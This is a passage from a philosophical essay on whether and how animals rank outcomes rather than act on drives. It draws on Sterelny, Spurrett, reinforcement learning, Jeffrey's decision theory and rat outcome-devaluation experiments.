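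Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, points out that an animal could have belief-like representations of its world and still act on a hierarchy of drives rather than preferences. Explaining why animals have beliefs therefore does not explain why any of them have preferences. He asks separately, "what use is a utility function?", and warns that his answers are speculative.

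His doubts rest mainly on a difference between signals from the outside world and signals from inside the body. Cuckoos and predatory fireflies profit from sending false signals to other animals, but the parts of a single animal survive and reproduce together, so no part benefits from misleading the rest. Natural selection should therefore make signals of need clearer over time. An animal that feels thirsty whenever it needs water can get by with a simple link between that feeling and drinking. If it is thirsty and tired at once, a built-in order of priority can settle which drive prevails. As Spurrett reads him, this order requires no representation of how good an outcome would be or of what each action leads to.

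Sterelny thinks that humans, their close relatives and perhaps a few other species have preferences as well as drives. One of his reasons, which the blog post *Drives and Preferences* (2005) picks out, is that gaining social status among primates has no typical look, smell or feel, so no simple drive could push an animal towards it. He also says that preferences free an animal from immediate feelings, and that animals can learn new preferences and rank them. He thinks that the strongest drive takes control and the others then make no difference, whereas an animal acting on its strongest preference can still take the weaker ones into account. The blogger suspects that this contrast is true only because Sterelny defines drives that way.

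Papineau doubts that any of these features separates preferences from drives. The male sex drive already has a target outside the body, even though hormones switch it on. Animals with drives can also acquire new wants. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on its way to food, it comes to value passing the landmark and will learn other behaviours that take it there. It is also unclear whether higher goals are free of feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, "Elliott", who had lost his normal emotional reactions and could think about an everyday choice for up to half an hour without being able to decide.

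Papineau's reply about ranking is less convincing. Sterelny had pointed to behaviour that serves two motives at once. Chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries while mating, which helps them avoid detection, and sparrows call others to join them when they feed somewhere risky. Papineau answers that any animal should manage this when the two behaviours are compatible, and that when they are not, one motive simply has to win. But this overlooks compromises. Suppose an animal's hunger has a strength of 5 and its thirst a strength of 4, and it has time to visit only one of three places:

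| | Hunger relieved | Thirst relieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeds** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Stream** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Juicy fruit** | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An animal controlled by its strongest drive goes to the seeds when hunger is stronger and to the stream when thirst is. It never goes to the fruit, which would best meet the two needs together. An animal that adds up the benefits goes to the fruit, because the weaker need still counts toward the total.

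As with the robot's two errors, the result depends on how the units compare. The animal could also assign the total of 6 to walking to the fruit tree, without representing the fruit or the relief it would bring.

### Honest signals can still be unclear

Spurrett disputes Sterelny's claim that internal signals are clear, and also denies that clear signals would make preferences unnecessary.

Spurrett notes that there is some conflict inside a body, since the genes in one animal do not always have the same interests and any large animal is home to other organisms with interests of their own. But his main point is that even an honest signal can be ambiguous. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Salt receptors respond differently depending partly on how much sodium is already in the body. Temperature signals are also complicated, because the skin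 has separate, unevenly spread receptors for warmth and cold. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about 8 to 1 on the human nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks, while the lips have almost none. To find out whether it is cold, the body has to combine many signals, much as a reed warbler combines cues about an egg.

Even an animal that knew all its needs exactly would have to work out what to do about them. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated one can drink, but it can also eat, since nearly all food contains some water. Each option has its own drawbacks and risks. Spurrett compares this to chess, where both players can see the entire board and still find it hard to choose a move.

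This is a good reply to the idea that one cue per need is enough. It gives less support to the claim that animals need preferences in Sterelny's sense, and Spurrett does not say that it establishes this. He thinks Sterelny picked the wrong target, because the core of the everyday idea of desire is strength of motivation rather than the representation of goals. In an earlier blog post, *Important Sources* (2013), he was puzzled that Sterelny made desire primarily representational, when most theories explain it as a disposition to act or in terms of pleasure, attention or learning. He also allows that if drives represent how strongly an animal is motivated to do various things, he and Sterelny may be using different words for roughly the same states.

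Schulz (2013), in *The benefits of rule following*, also finds Sterelny's account not fully successful, but draws the contrast in yet another way. A drive-based organism reacts to the world with behavioural reflexes, while a desire-based one consults explicit representations of what it ought to do. Those are representations of actions, so an animal could be desire-based in this sense without the representations of outcomes that step 1 requires.

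### One body with rival uses

Spurrett argues that preferences help an animal select actions efficiently, meaning that it gets more of what it needs for less cost. He starts from the variety of an animal's needs, such as calories, water, rest, shelter and mates. Most actions serve only some of these needs, and they have several kinds of cost. A trip to a waterhole uses energy and time, may expose the animal to lions, and prevents it from doing other things in that time.

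The animal also has only one body. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett imagines a creature built like a Swiss Army knife, with one appendage for drinking, another for putting food in its mouth and a third for scratching its head. It would have to be enormous and would carry many parts it hardly ever used. Real animals use the same parts for many purposes. A dog walks and scratches with the same legs, so it cannot do both at once.

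Something therefore has to settle which use prevails. In 1906 the physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the idea of a final common path, the last stage in the nervous system where competition between incompatible uses of the same muscles can be resolved. Where that stage lies depends on which movements are competing. Bending an arm is easier if the muscle that straightens it relaxes, and simple automatic connections usually make it relax. Tying a shoelace without falling over requires coordination at a much higher level of the nervous system.

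Competition for a final common path could be settled without values, either by fixed reflexes or by the animal switching between broad modes such as resting, foraging and fleeing. But the path is a convenient place for values to have an effect, and neuroscientists have found signals that vary with expected reward in the circuits that control monkeys' eye movements.

An animal that settles these conflicts well is solving an economic problem, because it is allocating what the economist Lionel Robbins called scarce means with alternative uses. To compare a drink with a meal or a rest, it needs to value them in a common currency. Calories can't serve as that currency, because the animal is sometimes short of water or time rather than food. The currency therefore has to be more abstract than any particular resource, and Spurrett uses the economists' word "utility" for it.

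Rats can make such comparisons quite finely. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between two levers. One delivered electrical stimulation to a rewarding part of the brain, and the other delivered sugar solution. In some tests, one lever delivered both. According to Spurrett, the rats switched levers depending on the sizes of the rewards and what they would lose by giving up the other lever. Shizgal and Conover concluded that an animal that chooses in this orderly way must represent competing rewards on a single scale.

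Spurrett needs only the weaker claim that a common scale is one good way to compare needs, and "must" does seem too strong. An animal could store a separate exchange rate for each pair of needs. With five needs, it would have to store 10 rates instead of five conversions into a common currency. The separate rates might also be inconsistent. For example, the animal might treat one unit of water as worth two of food, and one of food as worth two of rest, but one of water as worth only three of rest. A unit of water would then be worth four units of rest when converted through food, but three when converted directly. A common currency avoids these inconsistencies, but an animal with few needs might manage without one.

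Spurrett's conclusion applies only to capacities that have more than one use, and only where simple cues are not enough. A car's airbag needs no preferences, because no other use competes for it. Preferences will also evolve only if their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and natural selection can produce them by modifying an existing design. He expects them to evolve unevenly, so an omnivore might rank its foods in detail but use a much cruder method to decide when to stop foraging. It need not learn any of these rankings, since natural selection could in principle set the values.

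### What fixed priorities give up

Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including other sea slugs and their eggs. But a slug does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. Nothing in the slug represents eating those eggs as bad. Because the hormone stops it from eating anything, the slug also misses any other food beside the eggs, which Spurrett describes as "leaving money on the table".

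The hormone may still be a good solution for the slug. To eat the other food safely, it would need some way to tell it from eggs, which could cost more than an occasional meal is worth. Fixed priorities cause greater losses when a tiny gain in one need always outweighs a huge gain in another. Suppose an animal always puts safety before food. One feeding place is perfectly safe and offers 10 units of food. Another offers 100 units, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury as bad as losing 1,000 units. The expected cost of the risk is

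1,000 × 0.001 = 1

so the second place is worth 99 units and the first is worth 10. The animal goes to the first place anyway, and it would do so even if the second offered a million.

A defender of Sterelny could say that real hierarchies are more flexible than this. An animal might flee only when the danger passes a threshold, and the threshold might rise as the animal gets hungrier. A hungrier animal would then accept more risk for food without comparing the value of fleeing with the value of eating. Spurrett agrees that very hungry animals often take risks that well-fed ones avoid, and that this does not prove they have a single system of preferences. But he thinks preferences would be useful for selecting between options within a mode. Herring gulls, for example, prefer to sit on some eggs rather than others, depending on features such as size, shape and colour. Preferences could also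 help an animal decide when to change modes.

As a hierarchy acquires more adjustments of this kind, it behaves more like an animal that weighs values. But each adjustment has to evolve or be learned separately, and a new need would require new adjustments to all the old ones. An animal with a common currency only has to find out how much the new need is worth. Spurrett's argument here supports Sterelny's own suggestion that preferences help animals cope with needs their ancestors never had.

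### Preferences without a model of the world

Most philosophers who write about the evolution of minds spend more time on belief than on desire. Spurrett focuses on desire and argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. The two now work together, since wanting a snack won't send anyone to the pantry unless she believes there is food in it. But they may have evolved at different times, just as a method of storing food in tins was patented more than four decades before a general-purpose tin opener.

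His evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a field of computer science that studies systems which learn from rewards. A model-free system can store a value for each action in each situation. After acting, it adjusts that action's value according to the reward it received. It doesn't record what the action produced or which situations follow which. A model-based system also has this information, so it can look ahead and evaluate what an action would lead to.

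Model-free systems can find nearly optimal solutions to some action selection problems. They have no model of the world, but they do have preferences in Spurrett's sense, because they rank the available actions in each situation and because rewards are themselves evaluations. Spurrett concludes that preferences can be worth having without decoupled representations, and so could have come before them. He thinks the reverse order is less likely, because a model of the world is useless to an animal unless it affects what the animal does.

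Spurrett acknowledges two limits to what this shows. A program that learns chess without a model may still receive a complete and accurate description of the board, so its designers have already solved the problem of telling a bishop from a pawn. Many of these programs also have no body to control. His argument about final common paths helps with the second limit. An animal whose limbs have several uses needs some way to settle conflicts between them, even if it has no model of the world, and values could have begun as an improvement to that mechanism. He claims only to have described a possible history.

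Spurrett rejects the objection that an animal must already have something like beliefs if it can recognise a situation before ranking its actions. He argues that recognising something is much less than believing it, because a belief-like state should at least be able to play a part in the animal's thinking when whatever prompted it is absent. He mentions that sea slugs can learn from rewards, but that researchers have found no behaviour in them that seems to depend on stored information about absent things.

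That reply works for the slug but not for every model-free system. An animal could have one state for a tree and another for its own condition, and use both to calculate the value of climbing or resting. Its representation of the tree would pass Papineau's test for decoupling, but the animal would still be model-free because it would have no record of what climbing leads to. A model-free system can therefore have decoupled representations, but it can't have knowledge of what leads to what, which matters more for step 1.

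Behaviour that looks planned may not require such knowledge. A commenter on *Drives and Preferences* describes bears in California that have learned to look for the ropes campers use to hang bags of food from trees, and to climb up to the food. The commenter thinks the bears might do this without representing a goal, while the blogger sees no other obvious explanation for the behaviour. Model-free learning could explain it if a rope that had led to food acquired a value of its own, as Papineau's landmark did, and the bear then learned to look for ropes. There would be better evidence that a bear represented a goal if it lost interest in ropes as soon as it learned, away from the ropes, that the food now made it ill.

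### Two levers

Suppose a rat can press a left lever for food, which has a value of 10, or a right lever for water, which has a value of 6. After long training, a model-free rat has stored 10 for pressing left and 6 for pressing right, so it presses left. Then, in another cage without levers, the rat eats some of the food and becomes ill, and the food's value drops to 1. Once the rat has recovered and is as hungry and thirsty as before, it goes back to the levers.

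The rat updates the value of an action, Q, with the rule

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

where r is the reward it has just received. Each press therefore moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. If the rat always presses the lever with the higher value, this is what happens:

| Presses since the illness | Stored value of left | Stored value of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
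| 1 | 9.10 | 6 |
| 2 | 8.29 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.56 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.90 | 6 |
| 5 | 6.31 | 6 |
| 6 | 5.78 | 6 |

The stored value of left stays above that of right until the sixth disappointing press. By then, the rat has received 6 units of value instead of the 36 it would have received from the right lever. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the value of left would fall to 5.5 after a single press. But the rat would still make that press at any learning rate, because the rule changes the value of pressing left only after the rat has pressed left.

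A model-based rat instead records that pressing left gives food and pressing right gives water, and it separately values food at 10 and water at 6. When the food makes it ill, it lowers the value of food to 1. Back at the levers, it works out that pressing left is now worth 1 and pressing right is still worth 6, so it presses right on its first try. The job-seeker changed her mind in much the same way.

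A ranking of actions based only on past rewards does not satisfy Step 1, which concerns how the outcomes rank when the chooser selects. The model-free rat does select left because of its outcome in a historical sense, since the lever acquired its value of 10 by producing good food. Before the illness, it makes no practical difference that this value comes from past rewards. Afterwards, the rat still presses left because the food used to be good, even though the food is now worth less to it than water.

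Spurrett can accept this, because he says that preferences in his sense need not represent goals. The model-free rat may still be well designed, since if rewards rarely change, storing two numbers may take less memory and computation than storing a model and doing a calculation at every press. But if we accept step 1, Spurrett's argument that preferences are ancient and widespread doesn't settle how many animals choose.

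### Values learned for another bodily state

An immediate switch to the right lever might seem to prove that a rat represents outcomes. It doesn't if the rat has already learned separate values for different bodily states. Suppose the food loses its value because the rat has eaten its fill, and not because it has been ill. The rat has often been full before, and on some of those occasions it pressed the levers. Its stored values might be:

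| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | 10 | 6 |
| **Full** | 1 | 6 |

When the rat is full and returns to the levers, it uses the second row and immediately presses the right lever, without representing food or water. Preferences in Spurrett's sense can work this way, because they depend on the animal's condition as well as its surroundings.

This explanation requires many more stored values as the number of needs grows. With ten needs, each either satisfied or not, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible conditions, so a rat with two levers would need 2,048 values if it treated every condition separately. It would also have to try the levers in each condition. If a rat switches correctly in a condition where it has never used the levers, stored values are a much less likely explanation. The illness example is a better test for the same reason, because the rat is in its usual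 condition when it returns, and left still has the higher stored value for that condition. Psychologists have tested real animals with changes like these.

Drives could explain even the illness example. According to Papineau, Sterelny responded to the psychologist Tony Dickinson's experiments on rats by suggesting that rats have fairly specific drives and that their learned behaviour depends on which drives are active. Illness might remove a rat's drive for one kind of food while leaving it hungry in general. Suppose the rat's push towards each lever is as strong as the drive that the lever satisfies. If the drive for that food falls from 10 to 1, the push towards the left lever also falls to 1, and the rat switches immediately.

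But for this to work, something in the rat has to link the left lever with the drive for food and the right lever with thirst. That link is a record of what kind of outcome each lever produces, which the model-free rat lacked. The drive explanation can therefore account for the immediate switch only if it includes part of the model-based explanation. That part may be quite small. If the link only strengthens or weakens the tendency to press a particular lever, the rat could not use it to find the same food in a new place, or to avoid a new lever that it had seen deliver that food to another rat.

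## Ranking states of affairs

A rat might avoid a new lever because it has seen that lever deliver the bad food to another rat. To do this, the rat needs a representation of the food arriving that applies whichever lever produces the food. A link between its own lever and its own hunger is not enough. Food arriving is a state of affairs, the kind of thing that step 1 of the argument for a strict boundary requires a chooser to rank.

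In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz argues that people desire possible states of the world, although they ordinarily speak of wanting things, such as tea or a bigger flat. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and owning a cup of tea locked in a safe would not satisfy her. He also describes a shopper, Emily, who can't decide between a red mug and a blue one and buys the red one more or less at random. When someone offers her £1 to swap, she refuses. Her refusal makes no sense if she ranks only mugs, but she may care about the difference between two states of affairs, giving up a mug she owns and never having bought it.

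People can rank states of affairs other than their own sensations. A soldier who accepts a painful death to save her comrades, for example, will not be there to enjoy their survival. Even if only our own pleasure and pain motivate us, as some philosophers have held, we could still rank states of affairs, because being free of pain tomorrow is a state of affairs. A person has to represent tomorrow's relief to rank it, whereas an animal can simply feel something pleasant and repeat whatever it was doing.

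### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Savage's acts, which assign an outcome to every state of the world, can be as ordinary as going for a stroll with or without an umbrella, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Suppose a very comfortable stroll is worth 10, a comfortable one with an umbrella 7, and a miserable wet one 0, and the walker thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. The expected utility of an act f is

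U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) P(s)

where f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s.

| | No rain (0.6) | Rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without umbrella** | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| **With umbrella** | 7 | 7 | 7 |

So she takes the umbrella. But Savage's theorem requires her to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. With three outcomes and two states there are 3² = 9 assignments, and only two of them are the strolls in the table. One of the others gives her a miserable wet stroll even if it doesn't rain, which nobody could bring about. More detailed outcomes make this problem worse. If one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, she must also rank an act that produces it in cold weather.

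Richard Jeffrey avoided these impossible acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, people's beliefs and preferences are both about propositions, which describe states of affairs. "It rains on Saturday" and "I take an umbrella" are both propositions. An act is a proposition that the person can make true.

Jeffrey called the value of a proposition its desirability. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, also uses the term "news value", since desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If exactly one of the propositions S₁ to Sₙ is true, the desirability of A is

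U(A) = Σ U(A and Sᵢ) P(Sᵢ given A)

Suppose the job-seeker is considering a post by the sea. Taking it is worth 10 to her if her sister visits often and 2 if she doesn't, and she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance of frequent visits. The desirability of taking the post is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. A post in her present town is worth 6, so she prefers the seaside post. Then she hears that the railway line is closing and lowers her estimate of the chance of frequent visits to 25 per cent. The seaside post is now worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and her ranking reverses, although she values visits as much as before.

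The formula also covers things she can't choose. Suppose somebody else is deciding whether to hold a picnic in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. A picnic in Alder would be worth 9 to her and one in Buckeye 3, and she thinks Alder is nine times as likely as Buckeye. If she learns only that the picnic won't be in Cedar, that news is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4.

However, the fact that an act would be good news is not always a reason to do it. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes Jack, who can get to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, so news that he had hired it would be wonderful, but that gives him no reason to hire it. Causal versions of decision theory deal with this by evaluating acts by what they would bring about rather than what they would be evidence for.

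Jeffrey's theory fits step 1 more closely than Savage's because it ranks states of affairs directly, whereas Savage's ranks outcomes only through acts that guarantee them. A drawback of Jeffrey's theory is that a person must assign probabilities to her own acts as if she were observing someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions Isaac Levi's objection that such probabilities make no sense, and replies by Joyce and Rabinowicz that they do and that deliberation often needs them. The four steps do not depend on who is right, but they do depend on what it takes to represent an outcome, which neither Savage's theory nor Jeffrey's explains.

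### What does ranking an outcome demand?

One might reasonably demand five abilities of a creature that ranks outcomes, but only one seems strictly necessary, which is the ability to tell an outcome apart from the act that produces it. The model-free rat cannot do this because it has only a single number for pressing left. A person who dances for its own sake can do it, even though she values the act itself, because she can represent her dancing as something that may or may not happen and compare it with staying at home.

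It is less clear that a chooser must recognise an outcome when it comes about by another route. A creature could rank food from the left lever above water from the right one without knowing that food also comes from elsewhere. But most of what it learned about outcomes would then leave its ranking unchanged. The model-based rat avoided the left lever after its illness only because it treated the food in the other cage and the food from the lever as the same. So a creature needs this ability to update its ranking when the value of an outcome changes.

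An agent can rank outcomes without valuing them when someone else brings them about, though valuing them in that case makes the ranking richer. If the woman with a free afternoon is just as pleased when a neighbour fills the pool, that is good evidence that she values the full pool and not the filling. In one of Schwarz's exercises, a person's only basic desire is that a certain person in India is happy. But an animal that cared only about its own meals and safety could still rank one above the other. Indifference to what others achieve also doesn't prove that someone is ranking acts. A runner who wants to win by her own efforts doesn't get what she wants if her rival slows down on purpose, but winning by her own efforts is also a state of affairs.

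Evaluating a new combination is harder. Schwarz imagines someone who wants to be free of pain and to be admired, and who values the four combinations as follows:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| **Free of pain** | 5 | 0 |
| **In pain** | 1 | −5 |

Suppose she has experienced all of these except being both in pain and admired. Admiration added 5 when she was free of pain, so simple addition predicts a value of −5 + 5 = 0 for the new combination. But she values it at 1, perhaps because admiration matters a little more to her when she is suffering. A system that only adds up stored values will get this wrong, and a system that stores one value for each combination it has met will have no value for this one. A creature can rank familiar outcomes without being able to value new combinations correctly, but the job-seeker needs that ability when someone offers her a post in a town she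 has never considered.

The last candidate is representing an outcome's absence. This may look essential, because someone who wants a full pool presumably wants it rather than a pool that isn't full. Jeffrey's theory links the two values. If learning nothing has a value of zero, then

U(A) P(A) = −U(not A) P(not A)

Suppose a full pool is worth 8 and has a probability of 0.2. Then a pool that is not full is worth −8 × 0.2 / 0.8 = −2. This is only slightly bad news, because she already thought it likely. But an animal choosing between food and water has to compare only those two outcomes, and it need not represent the absence of either. Even if the alternative is to do nothing, it could act whenever the best available outcome was worth more than some threshold. If it also represented absence, its ranking would be richer, and it could, for example, take steps to keep something it already has.

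### Rewards and the division of possibilities

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz contrasts utility with reward in the reinforcement learning sense. A reward is a single number that arrives at a particular time. If an animal receives a reward of 5 at noon while eating in the sun, the number doesn't indicate whether the food or the warmth was good. A utility belongs to an outcome, so an agent can have utilities only if it divides what might happen into outcomes.

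Aronowitz calls this division a state space. It reduces the world's endless detail to a manageable set of situations and acts. Someone deciding between meat and dairy for lunch divides her possibilities differently from someone deciding whether to have something spicy, so they may eat different meals even if they have the same tastes.

Aronowitz claims that such divisions are part of what a person values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but she still plans her lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her old way of life.

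Aronowitz counts a person's state space as a separate part of valuing, because the way it divides up the world affects decisions and cannot be worked out from the person's current rewards. She agrees that a robot's state space in a hedge maze could simply reflect its values. Its designer could first decide what to reward, and then select the map that earned the most reward for the least computation. A robot that trims the hedges would need to represent their height, while one that only had to find its way out could use a simple floor plan. But people also get their divisions from their language, their upbringing and the layout of the places they live in. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is also where French tends to use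 a new verb.

Aronowitz shows that people's divisions influence what they choose, but her claim that the divisions are themselves values is less convincing. The French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction than the German speakers do. In another of her examples, Hamza wants to protect birds and knows that a window's coating matters more to them than its glazing, but when he buys windows he considers only whether they are single- or double-glazed. Aronowitz says that if he keeps doing this sort of thing, he is ambivalent about birds. But if he is horrified when someone reminds him about the coating and immediately changes his order, it seems more natural to say that he valued birds all along and planned badly. Masha's case is more persuasive because her division came from something she used to value.

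Aronowitz does not apply her claim to ideal agents. In Jeffrey's theory, dividing the possible outcomes more finely never changes the desirability of an act. Before the railway closure, the job-seeker could have split her sister's frequent visits into visits by train, with a probability of 0.5, and visits by car, with a probability of 0.25. If both were worth 10, the total would still be 5 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 8. But real choosers cannot consider every distinction, so their rankings depend on the ones they draw. If a rat represented two foods simply as "food", becoming ill after eating one would also make it less willing to press the lever that delivered the other.

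### Options

A ranking of outcomes can guide action only if the chooser connects them with things she can do. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) asks how a theory should describe these options. Suppose someone finds a shrub with blueberries, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they are poisonous tutsan berries. If eating a blueberry is worth 5 to her and eating a tutsan berry −50, then eating a berry from the shrub has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−50) = −6, and she should not eat one. But if her options included "eat a blueberry", that option would be worth 5 and she would choose it. An option's description therefore must not include facts she is unsure of.

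An agent's knowledge that she can do something is also not enough to make it one of her options. Schwarz discusses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill doesn't know which is which. She knows that she can cure him, since one of the drugs would do it. But because she has no way of knowing which one, "cure the patient" cannot be one of her options, and she should give drug A.

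Options have to be specific enough to distinguish everything the chooser can do. An experienced marksman selects from thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle, and he could not describe most of them. Schwarz takes his solution to this problem from robotics. He imagines a robot with a simple tag for each motor command. The tags don't describe anything, but the robot learns what tends to happen when it selects each one. It may learn, for example, that one tag has an 80 per cent chance of moving it to the left and a 20 per cent chance of leaving it where it is, and it can adjust these figures if the floor is slippery. Schwarz thinks we should understand all rational decision-making this way.

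If he is right, a chooser has to represent outcomes but needs hardly any description of her own acts, which makes step 1 easier for animals to satisfy. The model-based rat would need only a tag for each of its two acts, a record of what follows from each, and a ranking of food and water.

*Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes a more demanding account. It defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible for herself. Someone choosing a restaurant does not select from all the restaurants in town, because she may not know them all. A painter may choose between pictures that do not exist yet. Someone may imagine becoming a doctor but not think it possible for her, so it is not one of her options, however highly she would rank it.

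This is a plausible account of conscious deliberation, and it may be compatible with Schwarz's. He accepts that a diner may deliberate between pizza and pasta while leaving the wording of the order, and the muscle movements needed to say it, to lower-level systems. But requiring every chooser to judge that an act is feasible would be too demanding. A rat can compare the results of pressing two levers without any view about its own abilities, provided it can normally press both.

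### Does ranking outcomes require language?

Ranking propositions may not require language, even though people express propositions in sentences. Donald Davidson argued that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, which requires language, and R. G. Frey used a related argument to deny that animals have desires. Adina Roskies replies that Davidson's argument is unsound because no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes all its premises true, and that if the meaning changes between premises, the conclusion does not follow. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, thinks Davidson meant only that we could never confirm that creatures without language think. Even on that reading, his argument would not show that ranking requires language.

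In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez argues that some infants and animals think. According to *Review of Thinking without Words*, he argues that their decisions involve structured representations and reasoning about the consequences of actions, which is most of what step 1 requires. He thinks that thinking about thoughts requires language. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, a passage from the book, he distinguishes goal-desires, such as a desire for food, from situation-desires, which are desires for some state of affairs to hold. He argues that only a creature with language can attribute situation-desires to others, although one without language may still be able to understand that another animal wants food.

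This claim concerns what animals can attribute to each other, not whether they can want states of affairs. A rat can rank food above water without thinking that it has a preference. Bermúdez also holds that one type of desire about one's own desires requires language. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes might have such a desire, but choosing between food and water does not require one.

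In *Review of Thinking without Words*, Carruthers calls Bermúdez's approach "extremely cautious" because it allows animals at best a "proto-rationality" that differs significantly from human rationality.

Ranking states of affairs seems to require neither language nor full concepts, which a creature can combine freely with all its others. A rat's representation of food has to be available to only two processes, one that ranks outcomes and one that works out how to reach them.

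### Do people choose most of what they do?

Step 1 does not require conscious deliberation, so it does not rule out the hundreds of small selections people make each day with little or no thought. It would be odd if hardly any of these were choices. Schwarz points out that people do not consciously compute expected utilities whenever they face a choice, and sees no reason why they should. When the wind picks up, the marksman may adjust his rifle without thinking about it. The adjustment still depends on what he wants to hit and what he knows about the wind, so it may well result from a ranking of outcomes.

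A person can act from habit without ranking the result above the alternatives. Suppose a woman sets out for the beach on a Saturday and absent-mindedly takes the turning for her office. She has not ranked the office above the beach, so Step 1 implies that she selected the turning but did not choose it. This seems right, since she herself would call it a mistake.

On Monday she takes the same turning out of the same habit, and this time it leads where she wants to go. If no ranking of outcomes affects the turn, then she doesn't choose it on Monday either, although she would probably say that she did. She may have chosen to go to work when she left the house and then followed the route by habit, much as the diner says the word "pasta" automatically. That would explain why the drive as a whole is something she chose, but she would still make fewer choices than she thinks. If the turn itself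 counts as a choice, then a stored tendency to perform an action can be enough for choosing, and it is hard to deny that the model-free rat chooses its lever.

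## Experiments on animal choice

Experiments can help settle whether a rat presses a lever from a stored tendency or because it wants what the lever produces. The basic method is outcome devaluation, as in the two-lever example, where the food went bad away from the levers.

### Making the food bad

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. In the test that followed, pressing the lever produced no food, because a model-free rat that received the food it now disliked could have learned from that to press less. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

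The free food controlled for other effects of illness, which might make any rat sluggish or make it dislike the place where it had eaten. All the rats had acquired an aversion, and in the second experiment they had received the two foods in strict alternation within each session. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The remaining difference was that pressing the lever had produced only one of the foods, so the rats must have kept some record of which food the lever gave.

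It is less clear how they used that record. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, describe two possibilities. The thought of a goal might bring to mind the action that used to achieve it, or the animal might think of an action first and then of its outcome. In the first case, a food that has become disgusting stops prompting the rat to press, and the rat never ranks anything. The second is closer to step 1 of the argument for a strict boundary, because the rat represents an outcome before acting and can decide not to act.

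A test with two actions comes closer still to testing choice. Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. He paired one of these foods with illness, then gave the rats both the lever and the chain, with neither producing food. The rats performed the action that had produced the food paired with illness less often. This shows that they distinguished the two outcomes, but a rat would behave the same way if it had a separate tendency to perform each action, and illness weakened only the tendency linked to that food. It would not need to compare the two.

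### Belief and desire

Devaluation tests whether an action depends on what its outcome is worth. Another method, contingency degradation, tests whether it depends on what the action causes. After a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, the experimenter starts to deliver pellets when it has not pressed as well. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the usual measure of how much difference an action a makes to a reward r:

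ΔP = p(r given a) − p(r given not a)

If a press produces a pellet with probability 0.3, and pellets never arrive otherwise, ΔP is 0.3. If pellets then arrive just as often without a press, ΔP falls to zero, although a press is still followed by a pellet with probability 0.3. Animals press less after this change, which suggests they had learned what the lever did.

But a model-free system might do the same if it also stored a value for doing nothing. That value would rise as the free pellets arrived, until pressing had no advantage. In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson used a design that answers this objection. Their rats could perform two actions that earned different foods, and received one of those foods for free. The rats mainly gave up the action that earned the free food, whereas a higher value for doing nothing should have reduced both actions. A rat that receives many free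 pellets may also tire of them, which would make the experiment another case of devaluation. Even then, the rat would need a record of which action produced the pellets.

Liljeholm objects more generally that measures like ΔP mix up what an action causes with how good the result is. In one hypothetical box, the left lever produces food with probability 0.8, the right lever produces water with probability 0.8, and otherwise nothing happens. In a second box, each lever produces food with probability 0.4 and water with probability 0.4. To a rat that is equally hungry and thirsty, all four levers are worth the same. But once the rat has eaten its fill, only the first box lets it choose water over food.

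Liljeholm measures this with what she calls instrumental divergence. Let T₁ and T₂ be the probabilities of each outcome o under the two actions, and T* their average. Then

ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log₂(T₁(o) / T*(o)) + ½ Σ T₂(o) log₂(T₂(o) / T*(o))

The first box scores 0.8 bits and the second scores zero. In a brain-imaging study that she describes, people picked between gambling environments, and a model that counted divergence as a reward predicted their choices better than one that counted only money. Whether or not rats also value divergence, a test of choice has to use something like the first box, because in the second a preference between food and water gives the rat no reason to press one lever rather than the other.

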